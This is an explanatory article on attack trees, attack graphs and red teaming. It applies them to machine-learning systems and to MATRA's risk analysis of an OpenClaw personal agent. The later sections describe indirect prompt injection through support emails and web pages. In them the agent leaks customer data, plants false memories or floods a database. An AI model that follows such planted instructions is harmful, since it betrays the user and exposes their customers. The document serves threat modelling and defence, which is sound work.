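# Attack trees and red-team exercises for tracing how AI systems can be compromised

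## Attack trees, attack graphs and red teaming, and what AI systems add

Attack trees and red-team exercises are two ways to work out how an attacker could compromise a system. An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the root and the steps that would achieve it branching below. In a red-team exercise, people or software play the attacker and try such steps on the real system, with the owner's permission. Security engineers used both on ordinary computers and networks long before anyone applied them to machine-learning models.

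Attack trees and red-team exercises make up for each other's weaknesses. A tree sets out how someone could compromise a system, including by steps that nobody would want to try for real, but its numbers are estimates and it includes only what its makers thought of. An exercise tests whether an attack works, but it gives little evidence about attacks the team didn't try.

### A safe and its price

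Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, a magazine article that made the form widely known, took a physical safe as his example. Kuipers (2020), in *Analysis of Attack Trees*, redraws the whole tree, which in outline looks like this:

- Open the safe (OR)
  - Pick the lock
  - Learn the combination (OR)
    - Find it written down
    - Get it from the owner (OR)
      - Threaten the owner
      - Blackmail the owner
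      - Bribe the owner
      - Eavesdrop (AND)
        - Listen to a conversation
        - Get the owner to state the combination in it
  - Cut the safe open
  - Install the safe improperly, so that it opens easily later

An attacker needs to complete only one child of an OR node but every child of an AND node. For example, listening in is useless if the owner never mentions the combination. An attack path is one complete sequence of steps from an entry point to the goal.

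The analyst assigns values to the lowest steps, the leaves, and works upward. The values can be as crude as "possible" and "impossible". With Schneier's illustrative values, the only two possible attacks are cutting the safe open and bribing the owner. Monetary costs give a more detailed answer. An OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child, since a sensible attacker picks that one, and an AND node takes the sum of its children's costs, since the attacker pays for them all.

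An attacker without special equipment cannot cut the safe open. Schneier prices the bribe at $20,000. "Get it from the owner" is an OR node and the bribe is its cheapest child, so that node also costs $20,000. Nothing else on the way up is cheaper, so the root costs $20,000 too. If the safe's owners then pay the person who knows the combination more, and the price of a bribe rises to $80,000, the root rises only to $60,000, because threatening that person is now the cheapest option. The defence added $60,000 to the cost of one step but only $40,000 to the cost of the whole attack, and the money spent on pushing the bribe above $60,000 did not make the attack more expensive. A defence should therefore be measured by the change at the root, because the change at the step it protects can greatly overstate its value.

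The parts of the tree that matter depend on the attacker. In Schneier's example, bored graduate students will not usually resort to bribery or blackmail, while organised criminals can afford expensive attacks and will risk prison. A threat model is a description of who the attacker is, what they want, and what they know and can reach. If the safe holds $100,000, an owner worried about profit-seeking thieves can ignore every path that costs more than that.

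Schneier's other example, the email encryption program PGP, shows why building an attack tree is useful. In the tree, recording the victim's keystrokes or tampering with the program on their disk is so much easier than breaking the encryption that the length of PGP's encryption keys, which people argued over, hardly matters.

### When the arithmetic holds

Analysts can pass many values besides cost from the leaves of a tree up to its root, but the method doesn't work for all of them. In *Foundations of Attack Trees* (2005), Mauw and Oostdijk gave the diagrams an exact meaning and a condition under which the method is sound. They treat a tree as shorthand for a list of attacks, each a collection of steps. Their example of breaking into a building unfolds into three attacks: steal the key and open the door, force the lock and open the door, or pick the lock and open the door. An OR node pools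 its children's lists, while an AND node takes one attack from each child and joins them. Two trees that look different are equivalent if they unfold into the same list.

That leaves two ways to calculate anything. The analyst can unfold the tree and value every attack separately, or pass values up from the leaves, which is much quicker when the tree is large. The two agree if the AND operation distributes over the OR operation. For the cheapest attack it does:

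x + min(y, z) = min(x + y, x + z)

Mauw and Oostdijk give a counterexample in which the cost of defending against every attack depends on whether it is calculated by working up the tree or by listing the attacks separately. Suppose a goal needs step x together with either y or z, and blocking x, y and z costs 5, 3 and 4 respectively. Working up the tree, the defender can block x for 5 or both y and z for 7, so the answer is 5. Listed separately, the attacks are x with y and x with z. The cheapest way to block the first costs 3 and the second 4, and adding these gives 7. An analyst therefore cannot calculate a defence budget from a tree as simply as the cost of the cheapest attack.

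Passing values up an attack tree can give the wrong cost for even the cheapest attack if one step serves two purposes. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (2025) gives the example of an intruder who must get through a turnstile and then an office door. Forging a badge that opens both costs $100, while distracting a guard for $30 and sneaking in for $80 costs $110. The true minimum is $100, but passing values upward gives a higher figure because it counts the cost of getting through each barrier separately, even though one badge opens both.

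Mauw and Oostdijk deliberately left out the order of steps. Later work added it with the SAND ("sequential AND") node. *On Validating Attack Trees with Attack Effects* (2022) analyses the theft of login information from a car's infotainment unit. In that paper, a SAND node succeeds only if all its children succeed from left to right, while an AND node accepts any order. Kuipers gives the example of a burglar who must open a window before climbing through it. Order doesn't affect an attack's total cost, but it can change how long the attack takes. Two one-hour steps that an attacker can run side by side take one hour under AND and two hours under SAND.

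The attack-defence tree added defences to the attack tree, attaching each one to the step it hinders. *Attack-defense trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2014) gave this form its full formal treatment. It allows defences at any level of the tree, so a defender can protect one leaf or a whole branch. *Quantitative Questions on Attack-Defense Trees* (2012) works through an example with three alternative routes to a goal. The first needs two steps, costing €100 and €200, the second is a single step costing €400, and the third has a working defence, which makes its cost infinite. The root takes the minimum of 300, 400 and infinity, so the attack costs €300.

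An infinite value suits a defence that blocks an attack completely, such as bricking up a door. It would be wrong for most defences of AI systems, which are more like a filter that stops most malicious messages but lets a few through.

### Attack graphs and MulVAL

Drawing an attack tree by hand is feasible for a safe but impractical for a network of a thousand machines, each with its own software and permissions, because the description changes with every update. An attack graph is a network of conditions and attack steps, usually generated by software from a description of the system. Its central elements are preconditions, which must be true before an attack step is possible. The result of one step can be a precondition of the next, and the software follows these links to find attack paths that nobody drew.

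Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005) built *MulVAL*, one of the best-known tools for this job. It takes four kinds of input. A scanner on each machine reports which programs run there and which have known flaws. A public database describes what each flaw lets an attacker do. Firewall settings show which machines can contact which, and administrators specify who may read or change which data.

The 2005 version has 24 rules. Under one rule, an attacker can run code on a machine if a program listening on the network there has a known flaw, the flaw can give a remote attacker the program's privileges, and the attacker can reach the program. Under another, an attacker who controls one machine can contact whatever that machine is allowed to contact. The rules describe general kinds of attack rather than particular flaws, so they seldom need changing when a new flaw is discovered.

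The reasoning engine applies the rules to the facts, adds each conclusion to the facts, and repeats this until it can draw no new conclusions. In effect, each rule is an AND node over its preconditions, and rules with the same conclusion together form an OR node. The engine then compares what an attacker could reach with what the administrators allow.

In a simulated case, Ou and colleagues used MulVAL to analyze a small network with one flaw on the web server and another on the file server. An outside attacker could reach only the web server, but the web server could connect to the file server, which held the programs that staff ran on their workstation. MulVAL found that the attacker could take over the web server, use it to take over the file server, alter the shared programs, and wait for an employee to run one. This would give the attacker access to the files on the workstation, including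 a confidential project plan. After the researchers moved the web pages onto the web server and blocked traffic from the outer zone into the internal network, MulVAL no longer found the violation.

The tool also showed which patches could wait. On a real network with about seven hundred users, the scanner found four flaws on the workstation, but only one let an outsider in. The other three required existing access to the machine, and the administrators trusted everyone who had it, so they patched only the flaw that outsiders could exploit and avoided a reboot.

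MulVAL takes about 16 seconds to reason through 2,000 machines. It is fast partly because it assumes that gaining a privilege never hurts an attacker. Once derived, a fact stays true, so the engine doesn't need to track every order in which things might happen. MulVAL could reason about only 84% of the Red Hat Linux flaws in the database Ou and colleagues used, and it had no rules for flaws that leak or alter data without giving the attacker control. With an AI assistant that has access to somebody's files, leaked data may well be the main worry.

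### Red teaming

Software can chain only the rules that someone gave it, and an attack tree likewise contains only the attacks that someone thought of. In the "Attack Trees" chapter of *Secrets and Lies*, Schneier describes art thieves in California who used a chainsaw to cut through the walls of houses that had alarms on the doors and windows. To find missing attacks, he suggests giving the tree to someone else, having them add what they can think of, and repeating the process, possibly for months. The other remedy is to let people try to break in.

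The name "red team" comes from American military exercises of the Cold War, in which a red team played the Soviet side against a blue team. The exercises were meant to give planners an opponent who did not share their assumptions. Computer security had its own version, called "tiger teams". In the early 1970s, the US Air Force had specialists attack Multics, a computer system that many users shared, and they broke in. Companies later adopted both the practice and the military name, and AI developers began red-teaming language models in the early 2020s.

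Penetration testing is closely related to red teaming, but penetration testers usually look for as many exploitable flaws as they can find within an agreed scope and time. A traditional red team picks a goal, such as reaching the payroll records, and pursues it by any route the rules of the exercise allow, often without warning the staff who are supposed to notice. The exercise therefore tests detection and response as well as the software. A fixed benchmark is less similar to red teaming. It gives every model the same inputs, which makes scores comparable, but the inputs do not change when a defence blocks them, whereas a human attacker would try something else. AI developers use "red teaming" for anything from a months-long operation against a deployed product to an afternoon of typing hostile questions into a chatbot, so readers can infer little from the term alone about how much effort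 went into the testing.

### What there is to attack in an AI system

An AI system runs on ordinary computers, so it has all their weaknesses. The web server in the MulVAL example could equally be hosting a chatbot. Machine learning adds more parts that an attacker can target, and public catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS list known techniques for attacking them.

The earliest target is the training data. Someone who can slip examples into it can teach the model a wrong answer, or a hidden response to a particular trigger, and the effect may surface only months later. The finished model is a file of numbers that an attacker might steal or alter. An attacker can also exploit the model through its normal inputs. Small changes to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it, and repeated queries can reveal something about the training data.

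Many systems built on language models look up documents before they answer. Anyone who can edit a web page or shared file that the system retrieves can add text to the model's input without access to the model or the server. Some systems also have a memory that carries notes from one session to the next, so an attacker who plants one false note can affect every later conversation.

Tools have the greatest effect on how much damage an attacker can do. An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools such as email, a browser or a command line. An attacker who influences a chatbot can make it produce bad text, but one who influences an agent can also make it send or delete files. A system can also be compromised through the people who label its training data, the people who configure its permissions, and users who approve so many of an agent's requests in a day that they stop reading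 them.

### One stream of text

Language models' most distinctive weakness is that they do not reliably separate instructions from data. Older software had a version of this problem. If a web form pasted a visitor's entry straight into a database command, the database could run the entry as part of the command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the entry separately, so that the database never executes the entry.

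Language models have no equally dependable fix. The developer's instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents and tool outputs all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the words and pieces of words that it processes. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give some parts more authority than others. This helps, but the model learns the distinction from examples as a tendency, and nothing in its architecture enforces it. Developers also cannot have the model ignore instructions in what it reads, because a request to "deal with the points in this email" requires it to act on the email's contents.

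In a prompt injection attack, an attacker gets a model to follow the attacker's instructions. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on databases. The injection is indirect when the instructions arrive in material the model reads. For example, an attacker might email someone whose AI assistant sorts the inbox, and include text meant for the assistant. The recipient doesn't have to click on anything or even open the message.

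A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. The user usually enters it. In an indirect injection, the user is typically the victim, and the model may do something that is usually appropriate, such as forwarding a message, but do it for an attacker. An attack path can contain both if the injected instructions ask for something the model would normally refuse.

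### Steps that work some of the time

In MulVAL's rules, an attacker who meets the preconditions succeeds. Attacks on language models are less predictable. A model produces text one token at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same input can lead to a refusal on one run and compliance on the next. Even when the developer switches off the random draw, small differences in wording or in the surrounding conversation can change whether the model complies.

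A step against a model has a probability of success, and repeated attempts raise the chance that one will work. If an attempt works 2% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of fifty works is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Testers commonly report an attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have succeeded, but that figure means little without the number of tries an attacker gets.

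Probabilities also make the tree's arithmetic harder. Kuipers multiplies the probabilities of an attack's steps to get the probability of the whole attack. If an injected instruction gets past a filter 10% of the time and past the agent 10% of the time, that gives 1%. But multiplying assumes that the two defences fail independently, and the filter may well be another language model with similar training. If the same inputs get past both, the true figure could be as high as 10%, the same as with only one defence.

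Repairs differ in the same way. When the administrators patched the flaw on their workstation, MulVAL could drop the fact that the flaw existed and every attack path that depended on it. Further training against prompt injection usually lowers an attack's chance of success but leaves the path in place, and only testing can show by how much.

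## Early trees and graphs for image classifiers and machine-learning pipelines

In 2019, software security reviewers and the data scientists who built machine-learning models seldom knew much about each other's fields. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) is Microsoft guidance intended to help the two groups work together. It contains questions for a security review, such as how a team would notice tampering with its training data, and a numbered list of threats. Most entries include a description, possible mitigations, a counterpart in ordinary security and a severity rating.

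In targeted data poisoning, an attacker plants training examples that make the model wrong about particular cases. Marshall and colleagues compared this to malware that persists on a network and rated it critical. They compared poisoning that spoils the data in general to a denial of service and rated it one level lower. They considered data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning because there were no standard ways to detect or prevent it and many developers trained on unchecked public data.

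The list does not join these threats into attack paths. In one example, a company trains a model on oil futures data from a trusted website, and an attacker breaks into the website and alters the data. This attack path has two steps, but the list presents it only as an example of poisoning, and a reader cannot tell how hard the break-in would be or how the path compares with others. Marshall and colleagues warned in their introduction that ordinary security flaws help attackers reach models, but they left each team to work out which combinations mattered in its own system.

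*Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) built attack trees from a list of the points along a machine-learning pipeline that an attacker could reach. Designers could use the trees to choose defences and later to check that the finished system had them. The trees were high-level, and a person had to draw them.

### Machine learning in MulVAL

*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) extends MulVAL, a tool that chains rules over facts about a network, to find attack paths automatically. MulVAL already had facts about who could change which file, but it treated a training set like any other file. Altering a training set also changes the model that learns from it, and that model may run on a different machine.

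The extension adds facts for the components of a production system, such as the training data, the learning algorithm and the monitoring that detects drops in a model's accuracy. Researchers typically train a model by hand, on one machine, with a fixed dataset, but a company may retrain its production model automatically on fresh data, so poisoned data can reach the live model without anyone deciding to use it.

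New rules describe the attacks. One covers evasion, in which the attacker alters an input, often very slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. This rule is for evasion attacks that rely only on the model's final decisions, and it has five preconditions: a malicious person, a model, a weakness to evasion in that model, the ability to query it, and knowledge of its task. A rule for poisoning has ten preconditions, including permission to write to the training data and its labels, and a model that retrains continuously.

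### Eight experts and a severity score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard way to rate the severity of software flaws, did not cover attacks on models. Bitton and colleagues built a counterpart for these attacks from expert judgement, using the analytic hierarchy process.

People give more reliable answers when they compare two things at a time than when they rank a long list, but the number of pairs grows quickly. Fifteen attributes make 105 pairs. The process reduces the work by arranging attributes in a hierarchy and comparing only items at the same level. Splitting the fifteen attributes into three groups of five reduces the total to 33 comparisons, 30 within the groups and 3 between them. Bitton and colleagues put four categories at the top of their hierarchy: the access and knowledge an attacker needs, the attack's impact, its complexity and its performance.

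Each question asked an expert to compare two items on a nine-level scale. One asked whether an attacker would find it harder to get data similar to the training data or to manipulate what a sensor records, and by how much. In the standard form of the process, the answers fill a table of ratios, and the weights are the numbers whose own ratios fit the table best (its principal eigenvector, scaled to add up to 1). An expert who rates A three times as important as B, and B twice as important as C, should rate A six times as important as C. The consistency ratio measures how far the answers depart from this:

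consistency ratio = [(λ − n) / (n − 1)] / R

Here n is the number of items, λ is the table's largest eigenvalue, and R is the average value of the bracketed term for random answers. λ equals n when the answers are perfectly consistent. Bitton and colleagues asked experts to revise their answers whenever the ratio exceeded 0.1.

Eight experts in machine-learning security and cybersecurity completed the questionnaire. Their agreement was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Bitton and colleagues consider strong. An attack's severity score is a weighted average of its attributes. Impact and success raise the score, and anything the attacker must first obtain lowers it.

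The highest-scoring attacks were evasion attacks that need only the model's decisions, evasion attacks prepared on a substitute model, and attacks that copy a model by querying it. Poisoning scored relatively low despite its impact, because the attacker needs to write to the training set. Marshall and colleagues had ranked poisoning first, largely because the two groups made different assumptions about access. Writing to a company's internal database is hard, but writing to a public website that the company collects data from may be easy. The low score is therefore little reassurance for a firm that trains on public data.

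### Two paths through an example network

Bitton and colleagues tested the extension on an invented network with eight components: a web server, a prediction service, a training server, a store of finished models, a store of training data, a client application and two firewalls. The system retrained its model every hour. They limited the analysis to one goal, making the model give a wrong output, and to two kinds of attack, and MulVAL found a path for each kind.

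On the evasion path, the attacker poses as an ordinary client, sends queries to the prediction service and uses the answers to find an input that the model gets wrong. The poisoning path starts at the web server, which the attacker takes over through a known flaw. The attacker then uses the server's connection to reach the data store, exploits a second flaw there to alter the training data, and waits for the model to be retrained.

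The risk of a path is its likelihood times its impact. Each software flaw gets a probability from its CVSS complexity rating: 0.71 if exploiting it is easy, 0.61 if it is moderately hard and 0.35 if it is hard. Attacks on models get one of the same three values according to their performance. AND nodes multiply the probabilities. An OR node with two inputs of probability a and b gets a + b − ab, the chance that at least one works if they are independent. The two paths come to:

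- Evasion: 0.61 × 0.33 ≈ 0.20
- Poisoning: 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66 ≈ 0.10

The last number in each line is the impact. Poisoning has twice the impact of evasion but needs three exploits to succeed, so Bitton and colleagues conclude that the defender should close the evasion path first.

That conclusion depends heavily on the 0.35. The worked example uses this value for an attack with low performance, but the published formula assigns 0.71 to low performance and 0.35 to high performance. The formula is probably a mistake carried over from the CVSS scale, on which high complexity makes an attack less likely to succeed. With 0.71 instead, the poisoning path also comes to 0.20, and the defender has no reason to prefer one path over the other. The impact values are rough too. Poisoning gets 0.66 because it can cause denial of service as well as tampering, although the experts had judged denial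 of service the less severe of the two.

Later work from the same university replaced some of these judgements with data. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) estimates an attack's chance of success from a dataset of published attack results, and combines this with the owner's questionnaire answers about the system and a particular attacker. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025), a successor to the earlier graph, also extends MulVAL, this time for AI agents.

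### A tree for evasion attacks

Yamaguchi and Aoki (2023), in *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks*, went back to trees and focused on evasion. They wanted to separate measured numbers from estimated ones, which an ordinary attack tree mixes. An analyst can run a method to measure how often it fools a classifier, but has to estimate how likely an attacker is to get access to the system or put a sticker on a road sign.

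They derive the tree's nodes in three stages. The analyst first collects methods from the research literature in a table with four attributes: whether the change is physical or digital, whether the attacker makes it for one input or for many, whether it takes one calculation or repeated ones, and what the attacker must know about the model. The analyst then writes scenarios, each of which joins methods with the same attributes to the conventional steps needed to use them. A fixed pattern turns the scenarios into a tree. One branch of the tree for a stop sign looks like this in outline:

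- Make the classifier misread a stop sign
  - Physical change, made for one sign, by repeated calculation, with full knowledge of the model
    - Sticker attack (AND)
      - Generate the pattern with any suitable method (OR)
      - Carry out the conventional steps (AND)
        - Get information about the model
        - Put the stickers on the sign

Yamaguchi and Aoki score each method by multiplying its measured error rate by an ease-of-use value, which they set at 0.9 for methods in a ready-made software library and 0.7 for others. A scenario's score is its best method's score multiplied by the probabilities of all the conventional steps. Further up the tree, each node's score is the average of its children's scores, weighted by how often attackers would choose each route. The tree can also be used to find the smallest number of queries an attacker needs if they can't see inside the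 model.

Yamaguchi and Aoki tried 13 methods on three image classifiers, for road signs, chest X-rays and fashion items, using 50 test images. The road-sign tree had 68 nodes, and its root came to 5.39 × 10⁻⁵, with a minimum of 215 queries. Nobody should read that as the chance that a real sign gets attacked, because Yamaguchi and Aoki simply assigned the conventional steps probabilities between 0.01 and 0.1. The scores are more useful for comparing defences on one system, which they did for the fashion classifier:

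| Defence | Score at the root |
|---|---|
| None | 1.05 × 10⁻³ |
| Adversarial training | 1.58 × 10⁻³ |
| Halving the chance of getting query access | 5.38 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Query limit | 2.79 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Adversarial training and query limit | 1.31 × 10⁻⁵ |

Adversarial training trains a model on altered inputs so that it learns to resist them. Here it raised the score by half. It stopped the attacks that need full knowledge of the model and most of those prepared on a substitute model. However, one query-based attack fooled the retrained model more often than the original, and queries were the easiest route for an attacker. Once a query limit blocked that route, adversarial training helped. Testing the model against only one kind of attack would not have revealed this.

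The 37-fold reduction from the query limit is less certain than it looks. Yamaguchi and Aoki set every method that exceeded the limit to zero, which assumes nobody can bypass the limit. The weights also stay fixed, so up to 60% of the attackers in some parts of the tree keep choosing a route that no longer works. In Schneier's safe, by contrast, the thief turned to threats when bribery became too expensive. Spreading those attackers over the remaining routes in proportion would multiply the score by at most two and a half. Even then, the limit would cut the original score about fifteenfold, so it remains the best single defence tested.

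### Trees organised by harm

*Threat Modeling AI/ML With the Attack Tree* (Hoseini, Suutala and colleagues, 2024) covered a wider range of attacks. Hoseini and colleagues organised their trees by whether an attacker violates the confidentiality, integrity, availability or privacy of a machine-learning system. An analyst describes the system's architecture, identifies its assets in each setting where it operates, and then considers the attacks that could cause each violation. The researchers took the attacks and their root causes from a review of academic papers.

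Their scoring assigns a risk to each node and uses these to determine the risk of the whole attack. It is meant to be quick enough for routine use, whereas Yamaguchi and Aoki's method requires an analyst to run attacks on the model. Organising by harm also separates attacks that use the same access for different ends. Someone who can write to the training data might plant a specific error, which violates integrity, or make the model useless, which violates availability. A defender may care much more about one than the other.

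### From predictors to agents

Attack trees show how steps combine, but Jaal and Bahsi (2025) point out in *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* that they don't help an analyst describe a system or search it for threats. The paper uses STRIDE, Microsoft's older checklist of six threats: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The analyst draws the system as a diagram of data flows and goes through the threats that apply to each part.

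Jaal and Bahsi's example was a healthcare system that collects readings from patients' sensors and gives medical staff predictions. They found 18 threats to its machine-learning parts, 8 specific to machine learning and 10 conventional. The threats an analyst finds depend partly on how they draw the diagram. Some earlier studies had drawn the model as an outside party, which analysts using STRIDE check only for spoofing and repudiation. Jaal and Bahsi drew the place where the hospital keeps its models as a data store, so their analysis included theft and tampering. Four experts agreed that the threats were relevant, though one wanted each threat's impact stated. Jaal and Bahsi did not rank the threats.

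They also described how one kind of attack can lead to another. An attacker who eavesdrops on patients' data can also use the intercepted queries and predictions to build a copy of the model and prepare an evasion attack on it. The programme of BSides Tallinn (2024), a security conference where Jaal presented the work, went further, stating that AI-specific threats need some form of conventional attack first. The evasion path in Bitton and colleagues' network is a counterexample, since that attacker only needed to be a client. Language-model agents make such cases common, because an attacker can deliver an indirect prompt injection without breaking into anything.

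Neither the 2021 MulVAL extension nor the evasion tree has a step for a document containing text that the model might follow as instructions. Their attackers query the model, alter its input or corrupt its training data. Their example attacks also end when the model gives a wrong answer. In Jaal and Bahsi's hospital example, a doctor or patient then decides what to do with the prediction. An agent's output can itself be an action, and the result may become its next input, so an analyst has to trace who could have written each text the agent reads and which tools it can use afterwards. One example attack step in *MATRA* (2026), a method for analysing such agents, is an indirect prompt injection that arrives in a support email.

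## An attack tree for a personal AI agent: MATRA and OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers as a personal assistant. Users instruct it through a messaging app, and it can run shell commands, edit files, browse the web, send messages and keep notes in long-term memory. MITRE (2026) investigated OpenClaw incidents that February and stressed that the agent can act across a user's systems without continuous human oversight.

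Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues demonstrate *MATRA*, their method for building and scoring attack trees for one particular agent, on an OpenClaw deployment. Public catalogues list the kinds of attack that threaten language models, but a business also needs to know which of them would do serious harm in its own system. MATRA adapts the general *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) from NIST, the US standards agency. The analyst first decides which losses would matter, then looks for ways they could happen.

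### The developer's system and what it could lose

The example deployment is invented but realistic. A solo developer runs an online booking platform for businesses and uses OpenClaw for jobs such as checking recent sign-ups or deploying a fix. The developer talks to the agent through Telegram, and an email plugin lets it read and answer customers' support messages. The agent runs on Claude, Anthropic's language model. It uses shell commands to query the platform's database, which also serves the website, the payment-processing program and the reporting dashboard. The agent's workspace holds the platform's source code and a file of database credentials and keys to outside services.

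In the first of *MATRA*'s four stages, the analyst draws a data-flow diagram showing the programs, the data stores, the outside parties, and the boundaries between what the owner trusts and what they don't. Much of the later scoring depends on which tools the diagram places inside OpenClaw's optional sandbox, a sealed-off environment that can run programs without network access. Only shell commands and file operations run inside it, so the browser and the tool that sends messages are not contained.

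The case study leaves the sandbox off, as OpenClaw does by default. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes versions from spring 2026 that sandbox some commands automatically, but *The trust boundary*, part of OpenClaw's later documentation, still lists sandboxing as off by default, with shell commands running on the user's machine without a prompt.

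The list of assets also comes from the diagram, and this deployment has seven. They include the platform's end users, because the agent can write to customers in the developer's name and an attacker could exploit those customers' trust to steal passwords.

The second stage rates the harm. The analyst keeps only threat sources with a credible motive and a way in, which leaves four in this case. A malicious customer has low capability but can write to the support address. A competitor has moderate capability and can use email or a web page that the agent will read. An opportunistic outsider has low to moderate capability and relies on web pages. The fourth source is accident, because the agent acts on its own mistakes without asking anyone.

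For each asset, the analyst asks the system's owner what it would cost the business if a given source compromised the asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Low means limited harm and a quick recovery. Moderate means noticeable losses and a recovery that takes effort and extra resources. High means major disruption or significant losses, with a recovery that may be slow or impossible. The answers produced nine impact scenarios:

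| Asset | Impact scenario | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| API credentials | Someone steals the keys | High |
| Messaging accounts | The agent sends unauthorised messages | High |
| Workspace files | Source code or secrets leak | High |
| Conversation history and memory | Someone plants false long-term memories | Moderate |
| The agent application | A changed setting weakens its security | High |
| Production database | Heavy queries disrupt bookings and payments | High |
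| Production database | Customers' personal data and bookings leak | High |
| Production database | Booking or invoice records become corrupt | High |
| End users | Messages from the agent trick customers into giving up credentials | High |

Eight of the nine scenarios are rated high impact, so the ranking depends almost entirely on likelihood. The one moderate rating, for memory poisoning, is debatable. In *How we contain Claude across products*, an account of how its own agents have failed, Anthropic warns that an injection in an agent's memory loads again every time the agent starts. A poisoned memory is therefore a harm in itself and can also lead to any of the other eight.

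### From a harm to a place in the system

In the third stage, analysts build a tree for each scenario, with the harm at the root. The next level lists the objectives an attacker must achieve, followed by the techniques that could achieve each one and then what *MATRA* calls vectors. A vector is a technique used at a specific point in this system, such as the support inbox. Analysts find the techniques in catalogues such as those from MITRE and from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, and use the data-flow diagram to find where each could occur.

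Every scenario in the case study has two objectives under an AND node. To steal information, an attacker must manipulate the model and get the data out. To corrupt something, they must manipulate the model and have it carry out an unauthorised action. To knock out a service, they must manipulate the model and make it use up excessive resources. In the trees for accidents, "unexpected model behaviour" replaces the manipulation. The tree for the theft of customers' data looks like this in outline:

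- Customers' personal data leaks (AND)
  - Manipulate the model (OR)
    - Direct prompt injection
    - Indirect prompt injection, for example by support email
  - Get the data out (OR)
    - A tool that sends it (OR)
      - Shell command
      - Outgoing email
    - Content in the agent's chat reply (OR)
      - Content that the messaging app loads by itself
      - A link that someone has to click

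The analyst includes only vectors that could contribute to the harm in question. The trees for corrupted records, for instance, omit outbound channels.

### Two lookup tables and a weakest link

The fourth stage scores the vectors, again on three levels. The analyst compares the attacker's capability with the skill that the vector demands. If the capability is at least as high as the skill, the "capability fit" is high. It is moderate if the attacker falls one level short and low if they fall two levels short. The analyst then judges how likely the vector is to succeed against the defences already in place, which *MATRA* calls the residual likelihood. A vector that no defence addresses gets a high one. A lookup table combines the two ratings:

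| Capability fit | Residual likelihood low | Residual likelihood moderate | Residual likelihood high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

Each objective takes the rating of its likeliest vector, since an attacker will choose the easiest option. The scenario then takes the rating of its least likely objective, since all of them must succeed:

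scenario likelihood = minimum over objectives of (maximum over each objective's vectors)

Likelihood and impact together give the risk, from 1 to 9:

| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 (moderate) | 6 (high) | 9 (very high) |
| Moderate | 2 (low) | 4 (moderate) | 6 (high) |
| Low | 1 (very low) | 2 (low) | 3 (moderate) |

Eight of the nine scenarios have a high impact, so they can score only 3, 6 or 9. Such a scenario scores 3 whether a defence makes the attack impossible or only unlikely.

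A risk of 9 in the case study is worse than a risk of 3, but it does not mean three times as much expected loss, because the numbers only rank the risks. NIST's guide explains in a footnote, quoted in the FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30*, that its "likelihood" is a score and not a likelihood in the statistical sense. The institute, which promotes a rival method, also considers one of the guide's lookup tables broken and computes a replacement from numerical ranges.

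The rule for combining vectors can also understate or overstate the risk. If an objective has three independent vectors, each with a 30% chance of success, the rule gives 30%, but the chance that at least one works is about 66%. If a scenario has two independent objectives, each with a 50% chance, the rule gives 50%, but both succeed only 25% of the time. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may understate the risk when several moderate paths interact.

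MATRA's partial remedy is to look at each tree in two ways. The easiest-path view uses the rule above and shows what an attacker would probably try first. The whole-attack-surface view includes every feasible vector, so that an owner notices when several comparable routes remain open. The case study's scores all come from the easiest-path view.

### Customers' data and the channels that survive

Van hamme and colleagues trace how the malicious customer could steal other customers' data. The customer emails the support address and attaches a file containing instructions for the agent. The agent reads the attachment as part of its job, looks up other customers' records and sends them out. It does all of this in a single turn, so the developer has no chance to step in.

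By default, both objectives and the scenario have a high likelihood. The impact is also high because personal data is subject to privacy regulation, so the risk is 9.

Switching on the sandbox with no network access leaves the risk at 9, because the easiest outbound channel is as easy to use as before. The sandbox reduces the residual likelihood of sending data out by shell command from high to low, but the email tool and the messaging app that displays the agent's replies both run outside it. The likelihood stays high for outgoing email and for content that loads automatically, and moderate for the link, which someone has to click.

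The defence makes no difference when measured at the root of the tree, as in Schneier's safe example. It does reduce the whole attack surface, because it closes a channel that would otherwise still be open after the developer had closed the rest.

To close the rest, Van hamme and colleagues add an allow-list that restricts whom the agent may email, and output cleaning that removes or rewrites suspicious web addresses in its replies before they reach the messaging app. They report that every outbound vector then falls to low and the risk falls to 3. Injection stays at high throughout because the agent is supposed to read customers' emails.

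The risk falls to 3 only if the outbound steps take at least moderate skill. When a step is well within the attacker's ability, the capability fit is high, and the lookup table returns moderate even if the residual likelihood is low. Van hamme and colleagues say this attack needs no technical sophistication beyond a convincing message with embedded instructions. If the outbound steps are that easy, the risk falls only to 6.

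The allow-list also fits this job poorly because a support agent has to reply to customers, and in this scenario the attacker is a customer. A list strict enough to exclude the attacker would stop the agent from answering support email on its own, so the developer would have to send some replies personally or accept a weaker restriction.

### Two threats to one database

The case study also scores two other scenarios that involve the same database. In one, a competitor tries to take down the booking platform by putting instructions in a web page that the developer later asks the agent to research. The agent then runs a query that uses up the database's capacity. The website and the payment program depend on that database, so they stop working for every customer. The risk score for this scenario is 9 by default.

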